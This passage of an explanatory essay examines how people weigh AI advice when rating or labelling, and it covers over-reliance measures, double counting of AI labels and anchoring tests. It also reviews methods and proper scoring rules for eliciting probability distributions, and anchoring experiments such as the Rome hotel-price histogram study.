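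People who had been nearly certain gave the AI too much weight when it contradicted them, whereas people who were unsure gave it too little. Among those who initially gave "over 21" a probability of 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. By the same calculation, even someone who started at 10% should have gone no higher than 23%.

This calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to what the participant saw in the photograph. Kovach and colleagues point out that without some such assumption, almost any revision can be called Bayesian, because the participant might have thought the AI especially reliable or unreliable on that kind of face. One exception is a revision from exactly 0% or 100%, since no evidence should change a belief held with certainty. A participant who moves a long way from near-certainty may also have overstated their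 confidence at first, and the AI's disagreement was a reason to reconsider.

The researchers told half the participants how accurate the AI was, including its separate success rates for people over and under 21. This did not meaningfully change how they revised their beliefs, which counts somewhat against Collins's explanation, since that explanation requires people to take a stated accuracy seriously. But participants who received no figure guessed on average that the AI was 67% accurate, and those who were told 76% later recalled 68%, so the information had hardly changed their opinion of the AI. Rastogi and colleagues' participants saw the right answers during practice, which is probably more convincing than a stated accuracy.

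### How often to follow, and on which items

A person can follow the AI the right number of times but on the wrong items. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to separate this problem from following the AI too often or too rarely. It considers only items where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and defines *reliance* as the share of those items on which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. A person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often.

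Take 100 sentences on which a rater and an AI disagree. On 50 of them the AI is right 90% of the time, and on the other 50 it is right 30% of the time. These are the expected results for three raters:

| When the rater follows the AI | Right answers | Lost by following too often or too rarely | Lost by following on the wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 50 sentences where it is reliable | 80 | 0 | 0 |
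| On all 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| On 50 chosen at random | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Guo and colleagues call the losses in the third column *reliance loss* and those in the last column *discrimination loss*. They work out the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as the rater did. The gap between the ideal score and that score is reliance loss, and the gap between that score and the rater's actual score is discrimination loss. They then divide both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the score of the best blanket policy, which is 80 − 60 = 20 here. The rater who follows at random has exactly the right level of trust, but would do better by copying the AI every time.

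A reanalysis of an experiment with law-school admission questions found that people did over-rely on the AI, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss relative to an ideal decision-maker came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. That ideal may be unrealistically good, because in the main analysis it effectively learns the right answer to each distinct item from the data. The reanalysis reports that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

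Another reanalysis used an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also gave a yes/no prediction. People with AI advice gave probabilities that scored better than those of people without it, but their yes/no predictions weren't clearly better. The same people gave both answers, so this doesn't show that asking for a probability improved their thinking. Some probabilities may have improved without crossing 50%, which would have left the yes/no prediction unchanged.

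It can be hard to tell when following the AI is a mistake, even when the AI reports its confidence honestly. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards and a perfectly calibrated AI estimate of the probability that it was red. For one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that people tended to be less confident in red when red was likelier than the AI's estimate suggested. Among people who started with the worse guess, those in this group were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end with the better one than those who saw an unskewed sample or cards skewed the other way.

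To succeed, asking raters for distributions has to help them tell which of the AI's suggestions to trust. If drawing a histogram just makes them warier of the AI, it will reduce over-reliance, but they will also reject more of the AI's good advice.

### Why an overseer may need to judge alone

A doctor deciding on a treatment wants the best available answer, and should weigh the AI's advice by how reliable it is. But a developer often combines a rater's answer with the AI's label, or uses it to measure the AI's accuracy, and then even rational deference to the AI causes problems.

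Suppose the rater reports 35% for the bridge sentence, and the developer, who also has the AI's label, combines the two with Bayes' rule. The rater's odds of 0.53 already include the label, but the calculation multiplies them by 0.15/0.85 again:

0.53 × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.09

That is a probability of about 9%, the same result as a β of 2. The error comes from counting the AI's suggestion twice, not from anyone's bias. The developer needed the rater's original 75% to get the right answer, 35%.

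Adding raters makes this worse. If five raters each find separate evidence that favours "accurate" by 3 to 1, their evidence and one "inaccurate" label from the AI together give odds of 3⁵ × 0.15/0.85, or about 43 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. But if each rater sees the label first and sensibly settles on a 35% probability of "accurate", all five will answer "inaccurate". The majority vote will be unanimous and probably wrong, because it discards nearly all of the raters' combined evidence. A developer who multiplied their five odds together would get a probability of about 4%.

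Measuring the AI's 85% accuracy also requires independent judgments. If the people who write the answer key have seen the AI's labels, the AI will look more accurate than it is, as GPT-4 did in the tagging experiment. And if the AI gets worse on some new kind of sentence, the change won't show up in the judgments of raters who defer to it.

Raters can also double count evidence in their own judgments. The 35% figure assumes that the rater and the AI make mistakes independently, but if the AI had read the same two web pages, its label would partly repeat evidence the rater had already weighed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is only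 6.5%. If both do and their evidence is independent, it is 83.1%. But if both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second would add no information and the probability would stay at 6.5%.

Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap. If the overlap is small, the AI's advice helps. If it is moderate, a strong AI improves the person's decisions, but a weak one makes them worse, even though its advice contains some new information. If it is large, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. The model is theoretical, but Alex Moehring, who worked on the fact-checking experiment, said in an interview with MIT IDE that people fail to account for this overlap. He suggested training AI systems to concentrate on information that people aren't already using.

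In principle, a developer could remove the AI's influence afterward. Dividing the rater's odds of 0.53 by 0.15/0.85 recovers the original odds of 3 to 1. This requires a probability, because a verdict of "inaccurate" could have come from many different starting odds. The developer would also need to know how much weight the rater gave the label.

### Measuring the pull by altering the suggestion

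Researchers can measure the anchoring effect by randomly choosing which label each rater sees, regardless of what the AI actually said. The two groups of raters have the same evidence on average, so any difference between their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the label.

A large difference doesn't prove bias, however. If the rater who starts at 3 to 1 believes the AI is 85% accurate, the "accurate" label should raise their probability to 94% and the "inaccurate" label should lower it to 35%. If they believe it is 60% accurate, the two figures should be 82% and 67%. The test measures how much the AI influences the rater, but the researcher also needs to know how much influence the AI's accuracy justifies.

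Probabilities make that comparison possible. Divide the odds after an "accurate" label by the odds after an "inaccurate" one, and the rater's own evidence cancels out:

odds after "accurate" / odds after "inaccurate" = (a / (1 − a))²

Here *a* is the accuracy that the rater's answers imply. For 94% and 35%, the ratio is about 32, which gives an *a* of 0.85. If the AI is right only 60% of the time on these sentences, the raters are giving it far too much weight. With many raters, the researcher should average the logarithms of the odds, and must decide how to handle answers of exactly 0% or 100%, whose log odds are infinite. The formula also assumes that raters think the AI is equally reliable on accurate and inaccurate sentences.

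The rater's own evidence cancels out, so the test can't detect the mistake that Agarwal and colleagues found. Raters would pass if they gave the AI the right weight but were too sure of their own reading.

For a quality score, the researcher can shift the AI's suggestion instead of reversing it. If half the raters see a suggestion of 70 and half see 90, and their average scores are 58 and 66, then a 20-point difference in the suggestion moved the average score by 8 points, a ratio of 0.4. This ratio resembles a weight of advice, but raters don't have to give an estimate before they see the suggestion.

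Rastogi and colleagues came close to running this test when they reversed eight of the AI's predictions. But every participant saw the same eight reversed, so their answers can't be compared with those of people who saw the AI's real predictions for the same students. The researchers kept the number small because participants might have stopped trusting an AI that made too many obvious mistakes. A developer running the test on real rating work would face the same limit and would also have to keep answers to altered suggestions out of the training data.

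## How does one ask for a distribution and score the reply?

Raters' odds can be compared only if every rater means the same thing by "60%". A rater asked for a distribution about the bridge sentence could describe their own doubt about the date, what an expert panel would conclude, the spread of opinion among other people, or the variation in the chatbot's answers. These can differ a lot, so the developer has to specify which one raters should report.

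### What the probabilities describe

Suppose the rater thinks the page that gives 1932 is slightly more reliable than the one that gives 1934. The rater also knows that the 1932 page comes first in the search results and that most people will stop there. The chatbot almost always answers 1932. All of these replies could then be honest:

| What the distribution describes | Bridge sentence | Quality score |
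|---|---|---|
| The rater's uncertainty about a fact | 60% that it is accurate | Does not apply |
| The rater's uncertainty about an expert panel's conclusion | 60% that the panel would say "accurate" | 90% sure that the panel's score lies between 20 and 95 |
| The spread of opinion among people | 90 of 100 raters would say "accurate" | A quarter of experts would score it below 45, and a quarter above 75 |
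| Variation in the AI's outputs | 49 of 50 runs would give 1932 | Nine in ten fresh answers would score between 55 and 65 |

A developer who mistook the 90 raters in 100 for the probability that the sentence is true would be far too confident. A developer could make the same mistake with vote counts. If ten raters are each 60% sure that the sentence is accurate, all ten will vote "accurate". If six are certain that it is accurate and four are certain that it isn't, the vote will be 60% to 40% even though no rater has any doubt.

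*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) measures two of these distributions separately for each image: the share of annotators who chose each label, and the probabilities a model gives to the labels. It summarises each by its *entropy*, scaled from 0, when everything is on one label, to 1, when all labels have equal shares. With two labels, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 and a 95–5 split has 0.29. You can't tell from the entropy alone whether it came from a divided group of people or from one uncertain model.

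Sometimes the developer wants the spread of opinion itself. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when expert annotators persistently disagree because the concept is ambiguous, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a message is polite, but the bridge opened on one date, so a split vote about it only shows that some raters are wrong. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) draws a similar distinction, treating disagreement between annotators as a sign of uncertainty in the thing they are labelling, and low confidence or reliability as a sign of measurement noise.

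Researchers who study anchoring also have to choose between asking how widely a quantity varies and asking how unsure people are of its average. In the hotel-price experiment in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024), participants drew the distribution of actual room prices in Rome. Someone could be sure that the average was $200 and still draw a wide histogram, because some rooms cost much more than others. The researchers measured participants' doubt about the average with a separate question.

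### Ways to collect the reply

One probability is enough for a yes/no question, but dividing 100% among many labels is tedious when most get zero. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes a shortcut for labelling photographs. Annotators gave the most probable label and its probability, could do the same for the second most probable, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. Someone might put 60% on "cat" and 25% on "dog", then rule out six of the other eight labels. The last two could then share the remaining 15%. The instructions also asked people to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might answer, so the numbers partly describe the spread of opinion.

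Other designs ask for fewer numbers. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023), annotators gave a main label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an optional second label with no number. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had 480 annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible label, so that they wouldn't have to invent a probability. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares having raters pick one answer with having them tick every reasonable answer. A rater who ticks both "polite" and "impolite" may be quite sure that both are defensible, so the ticks record ambiguity in the question, not necessarily doubt.

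A rater can give an interval for a numerical answer such as the quality score, but only if the instructions state a confidence level. The histogram in the running example puts 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% on the five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100. If the weight is even within each range, the histogram implies a 50% interval of about 43 to 77, an 80% interval of about 27 to 90 and a 90% interval of 20 to 95. A rater told only to "give a plausible range" could honestly choose any of these.

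Another option is to ask for a low, a high and a best guess. The developer then has to assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose the rater gives 0, 100 and 60, and the developer draws a triangle with its peak at 60. This places 10% of the probability above 80, half as much as the same rater's histogram does. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* gives people more control over the shape. They state a minimum and a maximum, then use two sliders to adjust the mean and variance of a curve on the screen. In the *scenario* format, people choose a low, a medium and a high value and divide 100 points among them.

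A *quantile* is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. The median, for instance, has half below it. Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, found people's quantiles without mentioning probabilities at all. Their method starts with a minimum and a maximum and then asks a series of either/or questions. Applied to the quality score, with 0 and 100 as the limits, it would go like this:

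1. Is the panel's score more likely to be below 50 or above it? The rater says above.
2. Below 75 or above it? Below.
3. Below 62.5 or above it? Below.
4. Below 56.25 or above it? Above.

The next dividing point would be about 59. If the developer is content to be within five points, the questions stop there and 59 becomes the median, close to 60, where the rater's histogram divides in half. The same procedure on each side of the median finds the two quartiles, which together with the median split the distribution into four equally likely parts. In the researchers' surveys, the method took no longer than typing probabilities into bins, and people found it no harder. But an early mistake can spoil the later answers, because each question depends on the one before. More-or-Less Elicitation, which researchers have tested against anchors, also builds a distribution from repeated comparisons.

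A histogram collects the most detail in one reply. The designer divides the scale into bins, and the rater gives each bin a probability by typing a number, moving a slider or drawing the histogram with a mouse.

### A test of four interfaces

Crosetto and De Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested how well people can enter a distribution when they know exactly what it should look like. They showed 372 online workers 24 target histograms each and paid them to copy each one, with either 15 or 45 seconds per histogram. Each worker used one of four interfaces. In "click-and-drag", workers placed points on a chart and the software joined them into a curve. In the other three, they moved a slider for each bin, typed a number for each bin, or adjusted a ready-made bell curve using three handles.

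The researchers scored accuracy by adding up the errors in all the bins and subtracting the total from 100%. Putting 10% of the probability in the wrong bin lowers the score by 20 points, because one bin is 10 points too high and another is 10 points too low.

| | Click-and-drag | Sliders | Typed numbers | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 60.6% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy with 45 seconds | 65.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
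| Accuracy with 15 seconds | 55.4% | 38.5% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy with 7 bins | 68.5% | 70.5% | 64.5% | 48.3% |
| Accuracy with 30 bins | 51.8% | 25.7% | 20.0% | 47.5% |
| Frustration, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Targets with little or no effort, out of 24 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 11.4 |

Click-and-drag was also the fastest. Five seconds into the 15-second tasks, its users had reached about 20% accuracy, while those with sliders or typed numbers had reached about 3%. Its advantage came mostly from histograms with many bins. With seven bins, sliders were slightly ahead, and the difference in frustration between sliders and click-and-drag could easily be due to chance. So for a quality score with five bins, sliders would probably be good enough.

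Crosetto and De Haan invented click-and-drag, but they preregistered their hypotheses and reported the conditions where it didn't perform best. Their experiment left out one serious alternative, the *distribution builder*, in which people use buttons to add or remove small units of probability. Hu (2020) compared the distribution builder with sliders in four studies and recommends it. The click-and-drag experiment also had people copy a picture, which takes no judgment, so it shows how well people can express a distribution but not whether their own distributions are good.

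The interface can change what people report about their own beliefs too. Crosetto and De Haan also asked people to forecast New York's maximum temperature on 4 July, using 31 bins. Among those who engaged with the question, 8.5% of people with sliders and 6.7% of people who typed numbers put all their probability in a single two-degree bin. Nobody did so with the other two interfaces. The slider users probably weren't that certain, but didn't want to move 31 sliders.

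### Rewarding honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to how good a rater's answer was once the outcome is known, for example when the rater says 65% and the sentence turns out to be accurate. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the sentence is accurate and 0 if it isn't. The *logarithmic score*, in the version where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the rater gave to what turned out to be true.

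| Stated probability of "accurate" | Brier score if accurate | Brier score if inaccurate | Log score if accurate | Log score if inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that a rater gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If the rater believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is

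p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The rater can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A rater who believes the probability is 65% and reports 65% expects a score of 0.2275. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.35.

Many natural-looking rules don't have this property. Suppose the developer set the penalty to the distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring it. A rater who believes 65% would expect a penalty of 0.455 for saying 65% and 0.35 for saying 100%. Everyone who was more than 50% sure would have an incentive to claim certainty, and the developer would end up with verdicts again.

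Even a proper rule gives only a weak reason to be precise. If the rater believes 65% and says 75%, the expected Brier score gets worse by just 0.01. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, and a rater who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. A developer who uses the log score therefore has to limit the answers, for example to between 1% and 99%.

For a histogram, one can add up the squared errors over the bins, but this ignores the order of the bins. Suppose the expert panel's score is 85, in the top bin. The running example's histogram (5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 20%) then gets 0.845. A histogram with the first and fourth bars swapped (30%, 15%, 30%, 5%, 20%) gets the same score, although it puts far more weight at the wrong end of the scale. The *ranked probability score* accounts for order by using running totals. The first histogram has 5% of its weight in the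 lowest bin, 20% in the lowest two, 50% in the lowest three and 80% in the lowest four. A perfect forecast would have 0% in each case, so these totals are the errors. Squaring and adding them gives 0.93, while the swapped histogram gets a worse score of 1.50.

An interval needs a rule that rewards it both for being narrow and for containing the truth. If the developer paid only for containing the truth, every rater would answer "0 to 100". The *interval score* is the width of the interval plus a penalty for missing:

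interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the interval to the true value

Here α is the probability that the interval is supposed to leave out, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each point by which it misses adds 10 to the score. If the true value is 85, the interval 60 to 80 has a width of 20 and misses by 5, so it scores 20 + 50 = 70. The interval 50 to 90 contains the true value, so it scores 40, its width. If the true value were 75, both intervals would contain it, and the narrower one would score better, with 20 against 40.

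With a penalty of 10, raters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Raising the upper bound by one point always loses the rater 1, but it avoids a loss of 10 if the true value lies beyond the new bound. The rater should therefore keep raising it as long as the chance of a higher value is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance that the true value falls above it and a 10% chance that it falls below.

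All this assumes that raters care only about their average score. Holm and colleagues point out that someone who dislikes risk may draw a wider histogram to reduce the chance of earning nothing. One solution is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, raters should then want the highest chance of winning, however they feel about risk, but the scheme is harder to understand.

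### When nobody knows the right answer

Developers often ask people for judgments because there is no answer key. To score the replies anyway, a developer can mix in sentences whose accuracy experts have already established, without telling raters which they are, and score only those. The scores indicate how well raters did on the rest of the work if the hidden sentences resemble it. A developer could also have experts investigate a random sample of items after the raters have finished. For a quality score, the blind expert panel's average can serve as the reference.

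If the distribution describes the spread of opinion, the developer can score it by collecting the opinions. A rater who predicts that 70% of people will say "accurate", when 62% do, gets a squared error of 0.0064.

Other people's answers can also help score opinions about facts. In the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than raters predicted. If 30% of raters say "inaccurate" and the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while "accurate" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The idea is that people who know something others don't will expect to be in a minority.

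Scoring raters against each other is risky when they have all seen the same AI label, because agreeing with the group may just mean agreeing with the AI. The truth serum could fail in a similar way if the label influences more people than the raters predict. The comparison group should therefore be people who haven't seen the label.

A developer can also check whether people agree with the distributions they gave. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues calculated the median and the probability of deflation (falling prices) implied by each person's answers, then asked that person whether the figures seemed about right, without revealing where they came from. This check can show that a format has failed to capture what someone believes, though not whether the belief is accurate.

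### How the form changes the reply

The best evidence on how to ask for a distribution comes from inflation surveys. Central banks want to know how uncertain households are about future prices, and many copy a question from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. Respondents divide 100% among ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more.

Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, gave 1,301 Americans this question or one of 12 variants with different bins. The average forecast was −0.3% when they moved the scale down 12 points and 8.2% when they moved it up 12 points. The −0.3% figure depends on a guess about what people meant by the open-ended top bin, but the probability people gave to deflation doesn't. It ranged from about 36% with the lowest scale to about 3% with the highest.

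Bin width mattered just as much. People used about six bins on average, whether the bins were wide or narrow, so doubling the widths roughly doubled their apparent uncertainty. A rater might therefore look less overprecise just because the designer chose wider bins. Splitting the bins near zero into smaller ones raised the probability people assigned to inflation between −2% and 2% from 13.0% to 20.5%.

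Education and financial knowledge did little to reduce these effects. A German survey of more than 4,000 households tested two of the variants and found effects of similar size. *Survey design and professional forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' measured uncertainty about US inflation also shifted significantly when the survey changed its bins in 2014, although their true uncertainty hardly changed.

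Becker and his co-authors also asked people for a single best forecast after the histogram, and moving the scale had no significant effect on it. With only about 100 people per variant, they could have missed a small effect. But the result suggests that the bins mainly changed how people filled in the form rather than what they believed. In the journal version, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn that questions of this kind can produce spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

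One explanation, proposed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, is that people start from an "ignorance prior", spreading the probability evenly over whatever options they see, and then adjust too little. This closely resembles the classic explanation of anchoring, with the layout of the form as the anchor. A rater who knows nothing about the quality of the chatbot's answer might put 20% in each of five equal bins. If the developer split the top bin, 80–100, into four, the same rater might put 12.5% in each of the eight bins, raising the probability of a score above 80 from 20% to 50%.

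Labels can have the same effect. With "accurate" and "inaccurate" as the options, an even split gives each 50%. If the form replaces "inaccurate" with "wrong date", "wrong place" and "wrong name", an even split gives "accurate" only 25%. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a page in the replication database FORRT, lists a 2025 replication of a well-known 2003 study, which found a weaker effect in most of the scenarios. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that asking for a lower and an upper probability doesn't remove the effect.

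People may also feel that they should put something in every bin. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, found that about 30% of American households gave some probability to all ten bins, including the one for deflation of more than 12%, which last happened in 1921. About 20% used a single bin. When the same households answered in the scenario format, almost none mentioned deflation, but 26% effectively gave only one value.

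The either/or questions used by Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues avoid bins. In their US survey of 4,018 people, the estimated probability of deflation averaged 17% with the standard bins and 4% with the either/or questions. When people saw the deflation probability that their own answers implied, 42% of those who had used bins said it should be lower, compared with 18% of those who had answered either/or questions. In a laboratory test, participants saw numbers drawn from a known distribution and then described it. The either/or method came closer to the true mean and spread. However, it understated the chance of a negative number, while the bins greatly overstated it.

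Asking for a single probability avoids the choice of bins, but an answer of 50% is ambiguous. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute the surplus of 50% answers in surveys to people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". For the bridge sentence, a rater could answer 50% because they found equally good evidence on both sides or because they didn't look. An "unsure" button would help to separate these cases, and a drawn scale might too. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, found that people in a Dutch survey about health risks gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% when they marked a line than when they typed a number, especially if they weren't good with numbers.

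Some survey researchers reduce the distortion by centring the bins on each person's own best guess. In the UK survey by Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues, this cut the average probability that respondents gave to deflation from 13% to 7%. Judging by the inflation experiments, centring the bins on the AI's suggested score instead, or offering finer bins around it, would pull raters towards the AI's 80 even if that number never appeared on the screen. Starting the sliders at the AI's probabilities would be worse, since a rater in a hurry could submit them unchanged.

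## Does asking for a distribution weaken the pull of an anchor?

In the most direct test, an arbitrary number shifted people's answers less than half as far when they drew a distribution as when they stated an average. Some of that difference probably comes from the way a histogram turns a belief into numbers, so it is unclear how much less the anchor shifted the beliefs themselves.

### What the theories of anchoring predict

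Psychologists have proposed four main explanations of anchoring, which make different predictions about what happens when people answer with a distribution. Suppose someone has just considered whether hotel rooms in Rome cost more or less than $546 on average.

According to the *insufficient adjustment* theory, this person starts at $546, moves down in steps and stops at the first price that seems plausible. If anything from $200 to $450 seems plausible, they stop at $450. Asking for a histogram should then help, because they would have to put some weight on prices below $450.

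According to the *selective accessibility* theory, considering whether $546 could be right brings expensive hotels to mind, and those memories then influence the estimate. They should influence a histogram too, but perhaps less. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) cites an experiment in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of height much more than estimates of width. An anchor for the average price might likewise have less effect on answers about how prices are spread.

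According to the theory of *scale distortion*, an anchor changes how large or small other numbers seem. For example, $300 sounds cheap after $546, so a person estimating hotel prices will pick a higher number to express the same impression of the hotels. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) points out that, if this theory is right, making other judgments on the same scale should weaken the effect. Filling in a histogram involves many such judgments, so the anchor should matter less.

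Finally, the person may take the number as a *hint*, assuming that the researcher mentioned $546 for a reason. The hint is equally informative whether the person gives a histogram or a single estimate, so both should shift by about the same amount.

Before collecting any data, Holm and colleagues predicted that anchors would have a smaller effect with histograms. They reasoned that a histogram resembles the anchor less than a single number does, and anchors tend to have less effect when the question differs from them. They also thought that the mental effort of drawing a histogram would leave less for the anchoring process. In July 2025, two years after the experiment, they withdrew this second reason because earlier studies indicate that people need effort to move away from an anchor. A more demanding form could then make anchoring worse, which is a concern for raters who are already tired.

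No theory of anchoring is secure enough to settle whether asking for a distribution weakens an anchor's pull. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people adjust step by step, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. In four preregistered studies with 898 people, time made no detectable difference. Röseler and colleagues also consider selective accessibility refuted, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues think it fits their own results. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues also say that recent trials have failed to replicate scale distortion.

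Two of the four studies used unusual reply formats, and neither showed the usual anchoring effect. When 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter on a screen, the anchor had no significant effect, but the researchers had planned for 100 people and could have missed a modest effect. The reply format may matter a great deal, but neither study included a second format for comparison. The anchor was also marked on the line, which may have pushed estimates away from it.

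### The hotel-price experiment

Holm and colleagues asked 732 people in the US to estimate what a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome cost on one Saturday in February 2023. Four of the five groups first had to say whether the average price was lower or higher than a given number, either $134 or $546. These were the lowest and highest prices in the real data, but the researchers didn't explain the numbers to participants.

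Two of these groups then stated the average price, and the other two drew a histogram of all the prices, using 16 ranges of $50 from $0 to $799. Stated averages also had to be between $0 and $799. The fifth group drew histograms without seeing an anchor. Everyone practised drawing histograms beforehand, and more accurate answers earned more money, up to $5.

To compare the formats, the researchers calculated the mean of each histogram:

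| | Stated average | Mean of drawn histogram |
|---|---|---|
| After the $134 anchor | $292 | $339 |
| After the $546 anchor | $481 | $418 |
| Anchoring effect | $189 | $80 |
| Anchoring effect in standard deviations | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Anchoring index | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Average error after the $134 anchor | $115 | $86 |
| Average error after the $546 anchor | $217 | $147 |

In dollars, the anchoring effect was 58% smaller with histograms. But the histogram means varied less from person to person, so in standard deviations the effect was only 29% smaller. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average anchoring effect at about 0.83 standard deviations, so the people who drew histograms still showed a roughly average anchoring effect.

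The *anchoring index* compares the shift in the typical answer with the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

This ratio is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the median answer moves as far as the anchor does. The two anchors were $412 apart, so the median stated averages must have been about $218 apart and the median histogram means about $66 apart. Apart from the use of medians, a developer would get the same ratio by shifting an AI's suggested quality score and measuring how far raters' scores move with it.

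The anchors also changed the shape of the histograms. The average standard deviation was $151 without an anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one, so people who had seen an unexplained number reported less variation in prices. Without an anchor, people drew a longer tail on the expensive side (average skewness 0.36), but after the high anchor the histograms were nearly symmetrical (0.05). The low anchor made no significant difference to skewness.

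People who did better on a test of careful reasoning drew narrower and more accurate histograms. But no characteristic the researchers measured, including this test score, significantly changed how much the anchors affected people. People who were more willing to take risks drew wider histograms, so the data did not support the worry that cautious people widen theirs to avoid earning nothing.

Drawing a histogram reduced the average error by $29 after the low anchor and by about $70 after the high one. (The working paper's text gives $37 for the high anchor, but its regression table shows that $37 is only the additional reduction compared with the low anchor.) The true average was $279.50, and people who saw no anchor guessed too high. The low anchor therefore pulled people towards the truth, and histograms drawn after it matched the real prices better than those drawn without an anchor.

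### Does the histogram only hide the pull?

The smaller gap could be an artefact of inattentive answers. Anyone who drew a flat histogram, with equal weight in every range, gave a mean of about $400, the middle of the price scale, whichever anchor they had seen. If a fifth of people did this without thinking, and the anchors affected everyone else as strongly as they affected people who stated an average, the gap would fall from $189 to $151 even though drawing a histogram hadn't made anyone less anchored. In the 2025 journal version, Holm and colleagues report that inattentive participants did produce flat distributions with this interface.

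Flat histograms can't explain the whole reduction, however. They would have to come from 58% of participants, which would make the median $400 after either anchor and the anchoring index 0 instead of 0.16. The accuracy figures don't fit either. A flat histogram misses the true average by about $120, while people who stated an average after the low anchor missed it by $115. Replacing some of their answers with flat histograms would not have cut the average error to $86, unless the careless people would otherwise have made the worst guesses.

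The researchers' own checks are less helpful. Leaving out the tenth of people who did worst at copying a histogram in the practice task hardly changed the results, but someone can copy a histogram properly and then guess carelessly. The researchers also removed the weight people put in the lowest and highest price ranges, but cutting both ends off a flat histogram leaves its mean at $400. Holm and colleagues originally planned a better check, which was to exclude anyone who put 5% or more in either of those ranges. This would have removed every flat histogram, since each has 6.25% in both ranges, but the 2024 working paper doesn't report the results.

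A histogram might also shrink the differences between people without anyone being careless. The best evidence on this comes from a second reply that Holm and colleagues collected from everyone. People who had stated an average now drew a histogram, and people who had drawn a histogram now stated an average. They didn't see the anchor again. These are the differences between those who had originally seen the high anchor and those who had seen the low one:

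| Order of replies | Anchoring effect in the first reply | Anchoring effect in the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an average, then drew a histogram | $189 | $87 |
| Drew a histogram, then stated an average | $80 | $145 |

People who had seen $546 drew histograms with means $80 higher than people who had seen $134, and then stated averages $145 higher, so drawing a histogram did not remove the anchor's effect. Even when two people's histograms had the same mean, the one who had seen the higher number typically stated an average about $72 higher. Holm and colleagues suggest that the histogram captured only part of the anchor's effect, so the anchor could act again on the stated average.

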